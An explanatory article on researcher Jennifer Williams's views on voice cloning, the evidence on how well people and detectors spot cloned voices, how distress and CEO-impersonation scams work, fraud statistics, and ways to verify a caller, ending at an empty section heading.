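# Jennifer Williams on voice-cloning scams and election deepfakes

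## Who is Jennifer Williams, and what has she said about cloned voices?

Jennifer Williams is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Southampton, where she works on the privacy and security of speech technology. She has warned the public that AI needs only a few seconds of recorded speech to imitate the speaker. Scammers can use a cloned voice to pose as a victim's relative, and during an election, a cloned voice can make a politician seem to say things he never said.

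Voice cloning means using AI to produce new speech that sounds like a particular person, from recordings of that person. It is usually a form of text-to-speech, in which someone types the words and software speaks them in the copied voice. Voice conversion instead changes a recording of one speaker so that it sounds like another. Forensic speech researchers make the same distinction in the University of York's *Deepfakes as forensic evidence*. An audio deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio that passes for a real recording, usually of a real person. A patient who speaks through a clone of her own lost voice deceives nobody, so the clone is not a deepfake in this sense, though Williams sometimes uses the two words interchangeably.

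### Career

Williams studied linguistics before moving into speech technology. An old University of Southampton staff page, *Dr Jennifer Williams*, lists a first degree in applied linguistics from Portland State University (2009) and a master's in computational linguistics from Georgetown (2012). She then took a research master's in data science (2018) and a doctorate (2021) at Edinburgh. Before the doctorate, she spent five years at MIT Lincoln Laboratory building prototypes of text and speech technology. That work was for the US Department of Defense, according to *Privacy and Security in IoT Speech Technologies*, an AIoTHub notice for one of her talks.

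Her thesis was on "speech signal disentanglement", which is directly relevant to voice cloning. A recording of speech mixes several things, including the words and the sound of the speaker's voice. Disentanglement means training a model to represent these separately, so that an engineer can change one and leave the others alone. Swapping the voice while keeping the words is called voice conversion, and blurring the voice instead produces anonymised speech. Her current profile at the University of Southampton lists both voice conversion and anti-spoofing (catching fakes aimed at voice-recognition systems) among the uses of this research.

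She first worked at Southampton as a research fellow on smart energy management. She joined its Agents, Interaction and Complexity group in 2022, according to a speaker biography in the University of Jaffna's *IEEE Summer School On Computational Intelligence* (2023). In July 2023, according to the same biography, she also worked part-time at MyVoice AI, a London start-up that makes software for identifying people by voice, and was serving a two-year term as chair of the security and privacy group of the International Speech Communication Association (ISCA), the field's scientific society.

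Her university profile still describes her as the chair, but ISCA's *Security and Privacy in Speech Communication (SPSC)* lists Ingo Siegert as chair for 2025–2027 and Williams as a member of the advisory board. The newsletters of ISCA (2026) show that she has since become Secretary-General of the whole association and signed its October letter to members in that role.

OECD's *Jennifer Williams*, a speaker page for a 2024 summit, credits her with leading "a winning" Southampton entry in that year's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which was led by the UK Home Office. *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge Showcase* (2024), from the Accelerated Capability Environment, the government unit behind the challenge, lists Southampton's team, Safe and Sound, as one of six on the shortlist and announces no winner, so "shortlisted" is the safer description. Biometric Update's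 *UK tackles threat of generative AI with new deepfake detection challenge* counts 17 submissions and puts Southampton's among the few with a strong proof of concept. The University of York's *York forensic speech science team commended at Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026) reports that she also led a Southampton team at a later challenge event.

### Her public statements, 2023 to 2026

Williams's earliest and fullest statement on cloned voices is an interview she recorded with Sean Riley on 6 September 2023 for the Living With AI Podcast's *AI & Audio*. It was produced by the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, a publicly funded British research programme that also supported her work. At the time she was surveying how people feel about devices that listen to them, and much of the conversation is about smart speakers, hearing aids and whether a host should warn her guests about the Alexa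 in the kitchen.

In the second half of their conversation, Williams told Riley that one technique needed only three to five seconds of a person's voice to clone it. She said such a clone would be crude, probably good enough to get past some banks' security checks but probably not to trick the person's own mother. She said people's mannerisms and "disfluencies" (the ums, restarts and hesitations of ordinary talk) were hard to mimic, but simple sentences were "absolutely possible". When Riley asked whether simulating a voice was a viable technology yet, Williams said this was disputed because the answer depends on how one evaluates it.

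She also thought there were enough videos of her on YouTube for someone to make a deepfake of her. The same went for politicians, radio hosts and newsreaders, all of whom she called "somewhat vulnerable". Here she was concerned about their security and privacy as banks and other services come to rely on speech technology. She did not connect the remark about politicians to elections.

*Understanding and Developing Trustworthy Audio* (1 November 2023), a page from the Citizen-Centric AI Systems (CCAIS) project at Southampton, is the first of these texts to mention democracy. It describes a project on how the public sees its rights in relation to audio AI, which aims to inform regulators and standards bodies. The page lists Williams and Professor Sebastian Stein as the project team but is unsigned, so it is best treated as a joint text. It warns that people can use audio deepfakes to spread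 misinformation or to blackmail someone. It also says that few international standards exist for preventing or detecting them, and calls this a concern for modern democracy. It does not mention a specific election, country or incident.

Newsround, the BBC's news programme for children, interviewed Williams on 17 May 2024. The only surviving written record of her side is a short summary, CCAIS's *BBC interview on deepfakes* (2024). It opens with a question to readers about whether they knew that "a few seconds" of someone's voice are enough to impersonate them using AI. According to the summary, she talked to the presenter, Ricky Boleto, about how easy deepfakes are to make, their dangers, and how they could help people with disabilities. The line about a few seconds is CCAIS's wording, but it is reasonable to take it as her view, since she had given nearly the same figure eight months earlier.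 The summary leaves out the part about the mother.

For the programme, researchers at Southampton used clips of Boleto's voice and one picture of his face to make a video of an "AI Ricky" speaking, according to BBC Newsround's *Deepfake technology*. The video is a good way to show children how little material a fake needs, but it can't test the claim about seconds because the BBC does not give the length of the clips. The written article does not mention Williams. The BBC itself warns that a fake video of a politician could change how people vote, and the tips for spotting fakes come from Marianna Spring, its disinformation expert. Spring's only tip that would help on a telephone is to notice whether the person sounds a bit like a robot. She also tells children to look closely at fingers and faces, check the claimed date and place against the weather, and notice whether the person moves like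 a cartoon.

A month later Southampton advertised a doctoral studentship with Williams as the main supervisor. The advert, *Challenging Deepfake Voices* (2024), mentions "protecting democracy from election interference" as one of the reasons synthetic media matter. It too is unsigned, and Williams had a co-supervisor, Richard Guest. She probably contributed to both of these brief texts, but there is no direct quotation from her about elections.

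The later entries add little on cloning itself:

- In September 2025 an American collaborator's university announced a joint publication on devices that record their surroundings (Tufts University's *New publication on trustworthy AI* (2025)). It came out of the same survey project as the podcast, and its concern is privacy.
- On 13 May 2026 she gave an online talk. The organiser's abstract, in the European Association for Biometrics' *Voices That Lie* (2026), is about the duties of research institutions whose work can help forgers as well as the people trying to stop them.
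- On 18 August 2026 York announced a listening study that she leads with Ben Gibb-Reid, using a licensed AI replica of the actor Michael Caine's voice. The University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026) quotes Gibb-Reid, Caine and the head of the company that made the replica, but not Williams.

Any evidence Williams may have given to Parliament on cloned voices is hard to find. Nearly everything available on her own views about them, as opposed to what colleagues and organisers have written, comes from one 2023 podcast.

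### The benefits she sees

When Riley asked what audio AI was, one of the first uses Williams gave him was reconstructing a voice for people who cannot speak because of a disability or an injury. This has remained part of her message. The CCAIS project text mentions people who have had throat cancer and gives the example of the actor Val Kilmer, for whom the British start-up Sonantic built a synthetic voice that sounds like his own. BBC Newsround also credits the Southampton researchers with saying that someone who has lost the ability to speak through an illness or its treatment can hear their own voice again.

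She is less comfortable with cloning the voices of the dead. On the Living With AI Podcast, she recalled that after Paul Walker, the star of one of the *Fast and Furious* films, died, film-makers finished it by reconstructing his voice from earlier films and a relative's voice. His family consented, but she said nobody will ever know whether Walker would have. She could also imagine people connecting a dead relative's cloned voice to a chatbot so they could keep talking to the relative, but she did not think that being able to build such a thing was a reason to build it.

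Williams told Riley that some of the same algorithms are used for medical voice reconstruction and deepfakes, and that deepfakes can be satire as well as misinformation. A rule against the software would therefore affect patients as well as fraudsters. Consent is a better way to separate good uses from bad, and Williams emphasized it. She thought it might be wrong to reuse a person's voice without their agreement, noted that no regulation covered the area, and wanted the public, researchers and government to work out together what to do.

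### How voice cloning works

Before anyone gives a cloning system a voice to copy, developers train a model on recordings of many speakers. The model learns how written words become sounds, how sentences rise and fall, and how voices differ. In the process, it learns to reduce a recording to a compact description of the voice, in effect a list of numbers. These numbers stay roughly the same whatever the person says, and change when someone else speaks.

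To clone a voice, the software first computes this description from a short sample of the target's speech, then generates speech for a new text, shaping the sound at each moment to fit the description. Some systems skip the separate description and treat the sample as the opening of a recording, which the model continues in the same voice. Engineers call either method "zero-shot" when the model needs no further training on the new speaker. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a paper on the risks of voice generation, connects the arrival of zero-shot cloning with more sophisticated telephone fraud.

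This is why a model can clone a voice from so little audio. The sample only has to supply what is distinctive about that voice, and the model fills in the rest from what it learned from other speakers. Three seconds of speech, perhaps ten words, convey the pitch and colour of a voice quite well. But they don't show how someone laughs or where she hesitates unless she happens to do so in that time, so the model's version of these is a guess.

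Williams's claim about the bank and the mother makes sense in this light. She told Riley that the voice checks UK banks use build a model of the speaker's vocal tract, the passage from the throat up through the nose, whose shape works like a fingerprint. A short sample carries a fair amount of information about that shape, but a mother also listens for what the sample leaves out.

### How much audio a clone needs

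The three-second figure goes back to January 2023, when researchers at Microsoft described VALL-E, a text-to-speech model that could imitate a speaker from a three-second recording. In the same month *Warning* (2023), a paper on whether people can detect faked speech, said that a realistic-sounding clone required "only a few audio samples". Williams's figure of three to five seconds, which she gave that September, accurately described the state of the art.

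People still repeat the three-second figure, with uneven support. Moran (2026), in *The phone call that sounds exactly like your grandchild*, bases it on the 2023 research. Friends Against Scams, a British fraud-prevention campaign, says in a factsheet that criminals can copy a voice from a few seconds of online video. The performers' campaign Save Our Voices goes further, claiming that a voice can now be cloned *convincingly* in about three seconds, according to The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026). The newspaper then calls this a "speed", so it is unclear whether three seconds is the length of the sample or the time the software takes. The campaign made the claim in support of a petition for legal rights over one's voice.

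A demonstration in *Episode 97* of the security podcast Razorwire is better evidence. A guest copied the host's voice from five seconds of audio on the show's YouTube channel, using a free online tool, in ten minutes. This supports the modest version of the claim, that a few seconds of audio are enough to make a recognisable copy. It does not show whether the host's family would have believed the copy on the phone.

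The best evidence on how much audio a convincing clone needs comes from a 2025 experiment, described in Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*. People listened to real voices and clones, and found the clones just as realistic. Nadine Lavan, a psychologist at Queen Mary, said that making the clones had taken "only a few minutes of voice recordings", commercially available software, little expertise and almost no money, as quoted in The Star's *AI voice clones 'indistinguishable' from human speech, tests show* (2025). The researchers used minutes of audio rather than seconds, but less might have been enough.

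Another catch is that a cloned voice can sound realistic without sounding like a particular person. Queen Mary University of London reports on realism, but a clone that every stranger takes for a human could still sound wrong to the speaker's sister. The evidence suggests that a few seconds of audio are enough for a recognisable copy and a few minutes for one that sounds human, but neither figure shows how much it takes to fool someone who knows the voice well. Williams guessed in 2023 that a few seconds would not be enough. Cloning has improved a good deal since then, so her guess may no longer hold.

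How much this matters depends on the target. A politician, or an academic with lectures on YouTube, has hours of speech online, so a forger can use far more than three seconds. If the difference between needing seconds and needing minutes of audio protects anyone, it protects private people whose only public recording is one short clip.

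## Can listeners or software tell a cloned voice from a real one?

Listeners are better than chance at telling synthetic speech from genuine speech, but not by much, and good commercial clones can bring them close to chance. Software scores far higher in tests, but some of that lead came from a flaw in the test recordings that Williams helped uncover.

### The 2021 listening game

Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021) tested this with an online game, described in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*. Players heard one clip at a time, as often as they liked, and decided whether it was authentic or fake. They then saw the right answer and how a detector had classified the same clip. About half the clips were genuine speech. The rest came from 13 synthesis systems, with extra clips from the systems that had fooled earlier players. After excluding players who stopped before ten rounds, the researchers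 had 472 players and 14,912 rounds.

In the original game, people were right 80% of the time and the detector 95%. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports a later repeat of the game, in which people were right 72.8% of the time and the detector 95.5%. Neither team explains why people's scores differed. Players in the original game started at about 67% and levelled off at 80% after the first ten rounds, so the higher figure may describe only practised players.

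Players caught over 99% of the clips from one voice-conversion system, but only 50–60% of those from two advanced text-to-speech systems, Tacotron 2 and WaveNet. Native English speakers did slightly better than others, older players did worse, and experience in IT made no difference.

The detector's 95% overstates how well it could recognize fake speech, because it had learned to use the silence around the speech (see below). When the researchers cut the silence, a more advanced detector did about as well as the players and did poorly on many of the same systems. The 2021 study is therefore weak evidence that software detects fakes better than people do, though Müller and Choong use the 95.5% as their benchmark for that year.

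### The 2026 repeat

Müller and Choong, working without Williams, repeated the game with the same rules and new recordings. Their results, published in May 2026, cover 35,532 judgments by 1,768 people, with fakes from 138 text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They call this a "skepticism shift". They think people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but increasingly distrust real speech. That distrust would help anyone who wants to dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

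Greater suspicion is only part of the explanation. Players who had just become more suspicious would call more of everything fake, so they should also catch more fakes. Under signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgments, enough extra suspicion to lower accuracy on genuine speech to 64% would have raised accuracy on fakes to about 80%, but it stayed at 71%. So the players had also become worse at telling fake speech from genuine speech, as one would expect if the fakes had improved.

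The genuine clips had also changed. In 2021 they all came from one research collection of people reading sentences. In 2026 they came from three collections, including one of online recordings of public figures, which vary in sound quality. A muffled recording of a real politician may well sound more suspicious than a clean one of a volunteer. Müller and Choong do not separate this effect from a change in the listeners.

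The steady average on fakes also hides a large gap between systems. Players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial systems, the hardest group. They caught 65.9% from systems that build speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds text, and 75.4% from an older family of text-to-speech systems. A scammer today is more likely to use one of the first two kinds, so 71.2% probably flatters the listener he calls. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, a company whose synthetic voices were among those in the test.)

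Players improved a little with practice, from 67.0% correct in their first five rounds to 71.0% after more than fifteen, and stopped improving after about twenty. Age and native language no longer made much difference, but people who rated themselves IT experts did about four percentage points better than the rest.

The players were volunteers, mostly young, and heard only English. They knew to expect fakes and could replay the recorded clips. Someone who answers the phone gets no warning and hears poorer sound, but can ask the caller questions. The players judged only whether a voice was human, not whose it was.

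### What these error rates mean in practice

Suppose a listener as accurate as the 2026 players judges 10,000 recordings. The listener would correctly identify 71.2% of the fakes but would also mistake 35.9% of the genuine recordings for fakes. How much to trust the listener's judgments depends on how common fakes are.

| | If 1 in 100 is fake | If half are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes he calls fake | 71 | 3,560 |
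| Genuine recordings he calls fake | 3,554 | 1,795 |
| Share of his "fake" verdicts that are right | 2% | 66% |
| Fakes he calls genuine | 29 | 1,440 |
| Genuine recordings he calls genuine | 6,346 | 3,205 |
| Share of his "genuine" verdicts that are wrong | 0.5% | 31% |

When fakes are rare, almost everything he flags as fake is genuine. When half the recordings are fake, nearly a third of those he accepts as genuine are fake, or about 38% if all the fakes come from commercial systems. Ordinary voice messages from friends are closer to the first column, while unexpected calls asking for money are presumably closer to the second.

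The same arithmetic applies to software. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time. If it were equally accurate on real and fake recordings, and 1 in 100 were fake, about 85% of the recordings it flagged as fake would still be real.

These calculations use the same error rates however common fakes are, but the real rates probably vary. People who are not expecting fakes would raise fewer false alarms and miss more fakes.

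### Clones made from four minutes of speech

The Queen Mary experiment was a harder test, because every clone copied a particular person. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used a tool from the voice-AI company ElevenLabs to clone 40 speakers from a research collection, using about four minutes of speech from each. Fifty listeners in Britain judged 80 single sentences, half real and half cloned. They called the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. In a second experiment, another 50 listeners called 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices human. Across the two experiments, listeners were right 51–52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

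These listeners did much worse than the players of the game, partly because they weren't told the right answer after each clip. Lavan and colleagues had also cleaned up the clips. They removed breaths and background noise from real and cloned voices alike, and remade any clone with an obvious glitch. They reasoned, fairly, that a forger would throw away bad takes too. But they also kept hesitations and stumbles out of the human recordings, which Williams told Riley were hard to mimic. The experiment shows that a clone can pass as real in one tidy sentence read aloud, but a conversation would give a listener more clues.

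The study also gives reason to doubt the "skepticism shift". In a separate test, Lavan and colleagues mixed the same 40 human recordings with generic AI voices, which do not copy anyone and sound less real. Listeners then called the human recordings human 81% of the time, compared with 62% when the other voices were clones. Both groups were tested on the same day in October 2024, so public attitudes to AI had no time to change. Hearing better fakes was apparently enough to make people doubt genuine speech. The drop of 8.6 points between 2021 and 2026 could have the same cause, in which case it is weak evidence of how much people distrust recordings in daily life.

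Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, measured something else and report a result that looks far worse. They asked 47 Americans to mark the suspicious parts of 20 clips, of which five were genuine, five were wholly synthetic, and ten were genuine speech with synthetic pieces spliced in. The listeners marked only 8.3% of the wholly synthetic speech, which Erscoi and Kinnunen describe as below chance.

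This is not comparable with accuracy in the game, because a listener who marks only one odd word in a wholly synthetic clip scores close to zero, even though he has noticed that something is wrong. When Erscoi and Kinnunen pooled the answers, the group had judged all five wholly synthetic clips to be partly synthetic, which suggests that listeners noticed something wrong but underestimated how much was fake. Listeners also gave the synthetic clips the worst ratings for sound quality. The researchers labelled clips at random as coming from "a verified source", but the label had no reliable effect on accuracy.

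### Why high detector scores can mislead

Developers train a detector on recordings labelled genuine or fake, and it will pick up any difference between the two groups, even an irrelevant one. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021), which Williams co-wrote while at Edinburgh, identified an irrelevant difference in ASVspoof 2019, then the most established dataset for training and testing detectors. The genuine recordings had longer silences at the beginning and end. Engineers usually trim silence from the recordings they use to train text-to-speech software, so its output tends to start and stop abruptly.

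To test how well the length of the opening silence alone could distinguish fake clips from real ones, the researchers trained a small network on that one measurement. It was right up to 85% of the time. Its equal error rate was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is the error rate at the setting where a detector misses fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech.

Proper detectors also depended on silence. RawNet2, a leading detector of the time, had an equal error rate of 3.6% when trained on the original recordings and 15.5% when the researchers trimmed the silence first. When they trained another detector on the original recordings and trimmed only the test clips, its error rate rose from about 7% to 35%.

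The background sound during silences can be a fair clue, since a real room has faint noises that synthesis software may not reproduce. The length of a silence is a poor clue because a forger can add silence with any audio editor.

The organisers of the next ASVspoof contest, in 2021, responded by including hidden tests without the silences, and the top entries did worse on them, according to Elabid and Arar's *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026). Other researchers have since developed training methods that work better with trimmed audio. But people still use the 2019 recordings, and newer software can also rely on the silences. In November 2026, Elabid and Arar reported results for detectors they had built on WavLM, a more recent speech model. When they trimmed only the test clips, the equal error rate rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on which layer of the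 model the detector used.

They also cite evidence that the shortcut is largely specific to this dataset. By one measure, silence accounted for 13–14% of the difference between genuine and fake clips in ASVspoof 2019, as represented by two speech models, but less than 1% for recordings of public figures collected online. A detector that relies on silence would therefore lose much of its advantage outside the test.

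Removing the silence does not make a detector reliable either. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 33 teams tried to detect fakes after the organisers had altered the audio with compression, noise and echo. Detection remained difficult under these conditions, several of which also occur in phone calls and social media posts. Müller and Choong warn that detectors also often fail on synthesis systems that were absent from the training data. Their own detector averaged 94.5% but scored only 83.7% on systems that build speech piece by piece, whose fakes people also find hard to detect.

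### Williams and the Home Office challenges

The British government has twice invited researchers and companies to try their detectors on something closer to real cases, and Williams's Southampton team took part both times. The Accelerated Capability Environment's *Launching the Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2024) lists the 2024 challenge's five questions, including how tools could help people detect deepfakes. Teams had eight weeks and about two million real and synthetic items to work with.

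Southampton's entry was one of four that went beyond the shortlist to further testing and user trials, according to the government case study *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*. The case study gives no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how well the Southampton software worked. The organisers concluded that data more like real operations would have helped, which is much the same lesson as the silence paper's.

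CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge* says the 2026 challenge combined benchmark tests with a live event in January. Over four days, more than 350 people had to identify real, fake and partly manipulated media in scenarios that included election security and impersonation, according to the government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*. Williams's team worked with forensic speech scientists from York, who combined their own analysis with software tools. The University of York calls the partnership effective but gives no measurements. The commendations it reports, for explainability and collaboration, went to the York team.

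The Home Office and the Accelerated Capability Environment have also commissioned Williams, according to her speaker biography for the European Association for Biometrics.

Forensic experts still have no validated method for deciding whether a recording is a deepfake. Bartle (2026) describes a project in which the Metropolitan Police and York are developing methods for human experts to use alongside automatic detectors.

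### The Michael Caine study

Williams's newest listening study uses the voice of Michael Caine, which many people already know. She and Ben Gibb-Reid of York will play members of the public genuine recordings of Caine and clips of his AI replica to see how well listeners can tell them apart. The two researchers will also look for features of speech that might indicate that a voice is authentic.

ElevenLabs, which has an interest in the subject because it sells voice cloning, made the replica. The University of York says the money comes from its YorVoice project, and it does not list ElevenLabs as a funder.

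The researchers had published no results by early December 2026. Their study should help answer whether knowing a voice makes its clone easier to catch, which the game and the Queen Mary experiment left open. Caine is only a partial test, because most people know him from films, where he is acting, and have never had a conversation with him. A company can also work from decades of his recorded speech, so even a perfect replica would not show what a scammer could do with a few seconds of audio.

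## How do voice-cloning scams work, and how can a caller be checked?

Williams has said little in public about telephone fraud. Her most specific remark, made to Riley in 2023, was that a crude clone could probably get past some banks' security checks. CCAIS's summary of her Newsround interview mentions no particular scam. She does not seem to have described the two scams people now most associate with voice cloning, in which the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble or a boss who wants money moved.

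Her remark about banks has some support. The City of London Police, the lead force for fraud in Britain, report that some victims believe criminals cloned a voice to get through telephone banking security. Age UK's *AI scams* warns of the same thing. But losses from telephone banking fraud fell to £7.9 million in 2025, less than half the 2024 figure and the lowest on record, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the banking industry's yearly count. If criminals were often getting through with cloned voices, losses would probably be rising. UK Finance attributes the fall partly to fewer people banking by phone and partly to voice-recognition software, which suggests the software is still useful even if clones sometimes fool it.

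### The relative in distress and the boss

In a distress scam, the caller sounds like a child or grandchild who has had an accident or been arrested and needs money at once. The Florida television station WFLA reported a typical case in July 2025. Sharon Brightwell heard what sounded like her daughter on the phone, crying and saying that she had hit a pregnant woman with her car. A man claiming to be a lawyer then asked for $15,000 in cash for bail and told Brightwell not to tell her bank what it was for. She gave the cash to a driver who came to collect it. Her daughter had not been in a crash. Brightwell was certain that she had heard her daughter's voice, but without a recording of the call, nobody can confirm that it was a clone.

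The business version targets staff who can make or approve payments. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had received WhatsApp messages, then a call, from someone posing as the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The caller, who had Vigna's southern Italian accent, talked about a confidential acquisition that required a currency transaction, and said he was using an unfamiliar number because the matter was so sensitive. The executive became suspicious and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The call ended, and Ferrari lost nothing.

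A cloned call may also be only one part of a fraud. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million*, the FBI describes criminals using a cloned call to back up a forged email that asks for the same payment.

In *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*, Cole (2026) reports that American police say scammers also cloned a sheriff's voice. National Trading Standards' *Phone scams take sinister twist as victims' voices cloned* describes a British scheme in which criminals clone the victim's own voice and use it to fake her consent to direct debits. Being careful on the phone can't protect her from the call in which they use the clone, because she isn't on it.

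### What the clone adds

Distress scams are older than voice cloning. A caller could sob "Grandma, it's me", blame a bad line for sounding odd, and wait for the victim to supply a name. The text-message version, known in Britain as "Hi Mum", needs no voice. Oliver Little of the City of London Police told London Assembly members that criminals could use technology to turn those texts into a realistic voice, according to EC1 Echo's *Londoners disproportionately targeted by online fraudsters*. He added that plenty of basic frauds still work.

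A voice clone lets a scammer sound like a particular person. In listening tests described in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), people took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. This likeness matters more to a scammer than whether the voice sounds human, because an accomplice could also supply a human voice. The listeners presumably did not know the speakers, so someone who knows the voice well, such as the speaker's mother, might do better.

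The rest of the scam works as it did before voice cloning. The caller presses the victim to act before ringing anyone, and to keep the request secret from any bank clerk or colleague who might object. The caller also has to know whom to ring and which names to use. The direct-debit gang gets such details by phoning people with a bogus "lifestyle survey" about their health, finances and personal lives.

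*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a scam's success depends on its story. The team recruited 4,100 American adults and gave each of them a recording or transcript of a call based on one of five scam scripts, ranging from a fake Mastercard call to a sister in distress. Across the AI versions, 16.5% of people said they would comply or were unsure. For the sister, whose voice was cloned, the figure was 36.1%, according to the team's summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*. But a charity appeal read by a human, with no relative or cloned voice, reached 32.6%. How persuasive people found the caller was the best predictor of whether they would comply, whether or not they thought the caller was AI.

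No participant heard a clone of their own sister's voice, so the 36.1% mostly reflects how persuasive the story was. A familiar voice might raise that figure. But people judging a recording have no money at stake, and many who say they are unsure would never pay.

Heiding and colleagues think the main danger is cheap automation rather than unusually persuasive AI. They estimate that a scam operation paying human callers American wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the six AI systems they studied would make $1–3 an hour. At that rate, a scammer would need 226 to 655 days of non-stop calling to recover the cost of building the system, though better models could make it more profitable. Using American wages also makes AI look better by comparison. A foreword to UK Finance's report, by two fraud-prevention firms, describes criminal compounds staffed by trafficking victims, whose labour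 costs far less.

### How common are these scams?

The best-known British figure comes from an August 2024 survey for Starling Bank, in which 28% of UK adults said they *thought* an AI voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year. *Question EVERYTHING*, a page from Surrey's police and crime commissioner, reports this correctly. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* omits "thought" and presents the 28%, which would be about 15 million people, as actual targets.

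Recorded complaints and losses are far smaller. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports the FBI's 2025 total for AI-driven scams, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* breaks it down.

| What the figure counts | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| UK adults who think a voice-cloning scam targeted them, 2024 survey | 28% | Surrey PCC |
| Reports to police in which the victim named AI, 2025–26 | 956 reports, £9.6m lost | City of London Police |
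| Complaints to the FBI that refer to AI, 2025 | 22,364 complaints, $893m lost | PYMNTS |
| Distress scams with a relative's cloned voice, US, 2025 | over $5m lost | iTnews |
| Business email fraud involving AI, US, 2025 | over $30m lost | iTnews |
| Confirmed "CEO fraud" by any method, UK, 2025 | 197 cases, £5.6m lost | UK Finance |

Cloned voices account for only part of the AI totals. Distress scams made up less than 1% of the AI-linked losses the FBI recorded. The $30 million for business email fraud includes AI-written emails as well as calls. It is about 1% of the $3 billion the FBI lists for all business email fraud. In the British police reports that mention AI, the most common crime was investment fraud, often involving a fake video of a celebrity.

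Those British reports did rise steeply, from 193 the year before, and the losses rose from £1.2 million. Some of the increase may be because victims have become more likely to suspect AI. UK Finance's figures show that losses from CEO fraud fell by 53% in 2025. Losses also fell in its "impersonation: other" category, which probably includes most scams involving fake relatives. The industry credits its own controls and public education, so cloning could be growing while other fraud in these categories falls. But it is not yet driving up total losses in either category.

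The survey and the official records differ so much partly because they measure different events. Starling's respondents only had to suspect a cloned voice, so a recorded sales call or a strange silence on the line could count. They also reported attempts, most of which presumably fail, whereas UK Finance counts a case only when someone has lost money.

Fraud is often under-reported, as AARP, an American organisation for older people, points out. A victim who never realises that the voice was cloned cannot report it as a clone. UK Finance sorts cases into eight types of scam, none of which is voice cloning, so it counts a payment prompted by a clone of a boss's voice as CEO fraud. Abertay University cites UK Finance's previous report for an average loss of £595 per deepfake call, which is hard to reconcile with those categories. Voice cloning is also sometimes over-reported, since some victims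 will blame AI when the crying voice was an accomplice's.

The police and FBI figures probably understate the losses, while the 28% is better evidence of suspicion than of crime. Under-reporting alone is unlikely to explain the gap between them. If only one victim in a hundred went to the police, 956 reports would still represent fewer than 100,000 people, most of them victims of other kinds of AI fraud.

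### Ways to check a caller

Williams does not appear to have published any advice on how to check whether a voice is real.

The most useful advice from others doesn't rely on the sound of the voice, which can mislead. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) reproduced the hesitations that Williams had thought difficult for a clone by typing "uh" and "um" into scam scripts before giving them to the software. Their 22 listeners relied heavily on pauses and filler words, and six of the eight AI clips fooled a majority of them. The study was small and used generic voices, so it doesn't show that software can copy one person's own way of hesitating, but an "um" is no longer strong evidence that a caller is human. Similarly, Age UK used to consider it good advice to ask someone on a video call to turn their head or wave, but says fakes can now pass that test.

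A person can check a caller by hanging up and ringing the supposed caller on a number already known to be theirs. The Cyber Helpline's *Using the Voices of Family* recommends this and warns against using any contact details the caller provides. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, likewise advises hanging up and verifying through another channel. Customers of most big British banks can ring 159 to reach their bank, according to the Wisbech Standard's report on Starling's warning.

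This check works however good the clone is. It also works against spoofing, in which the scammer makes a false number appear on the victim's screen. Surrey PCC warns that a scam call can seem to come from a relative's phone. But spoofing changes only what the screen shows, so a new call to the relative's number still reaches the relative.

The check fails if the scammer has taken over the relative's phone number, which is rarer and takes more work. More often, nobody answers. Scammers prepare for this by saying the phone is broken or the police have taken it. The next step is to ring someone else likely to know where the relative is, even if the caller has insisted on secrecy.

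Surrey PCC suggests that families agree a code word. Even a scammer with hours of someone's recorded speech won't know the word if the family chose it in private and never posted it or sent it in a message that someone else could read. The family has to agree it before the call, and a real daughter who has just crashed her car may well forget it. Failing to give the word is therefore a reason to call back, but it doesn't prove fraud. In a case like Brightwell's, the cloned voice may also speak only briefly before a "lawyer" takes over, and nobody would expect the lawyer to know the word. A scammer could also ring the daughter first, using a clone of her mother's voice, and ask her for the word.

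**The personal question.** Surrey PCC also suggests asking for exact details of a shared memory, and tells people never to prompt the caller by giving information away. This needs no preparation, and it worked at Ferrari. But many answers are easy to find. A pet's name or last summer's holiday may be on social media, and criminals also phone people to collect such details, as in the bogus lifestyle surveys. The Ferrari question was good because it concerned a recent, private conversation. A real relative can still get such a question wrong, especially when upset.

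The call-back check is the best of the three for most people because it doesn't require preparation or a good memory. But all three require the victim to stop and think, which the scammer's urgency is meant to prevent.

### Do warnings help?

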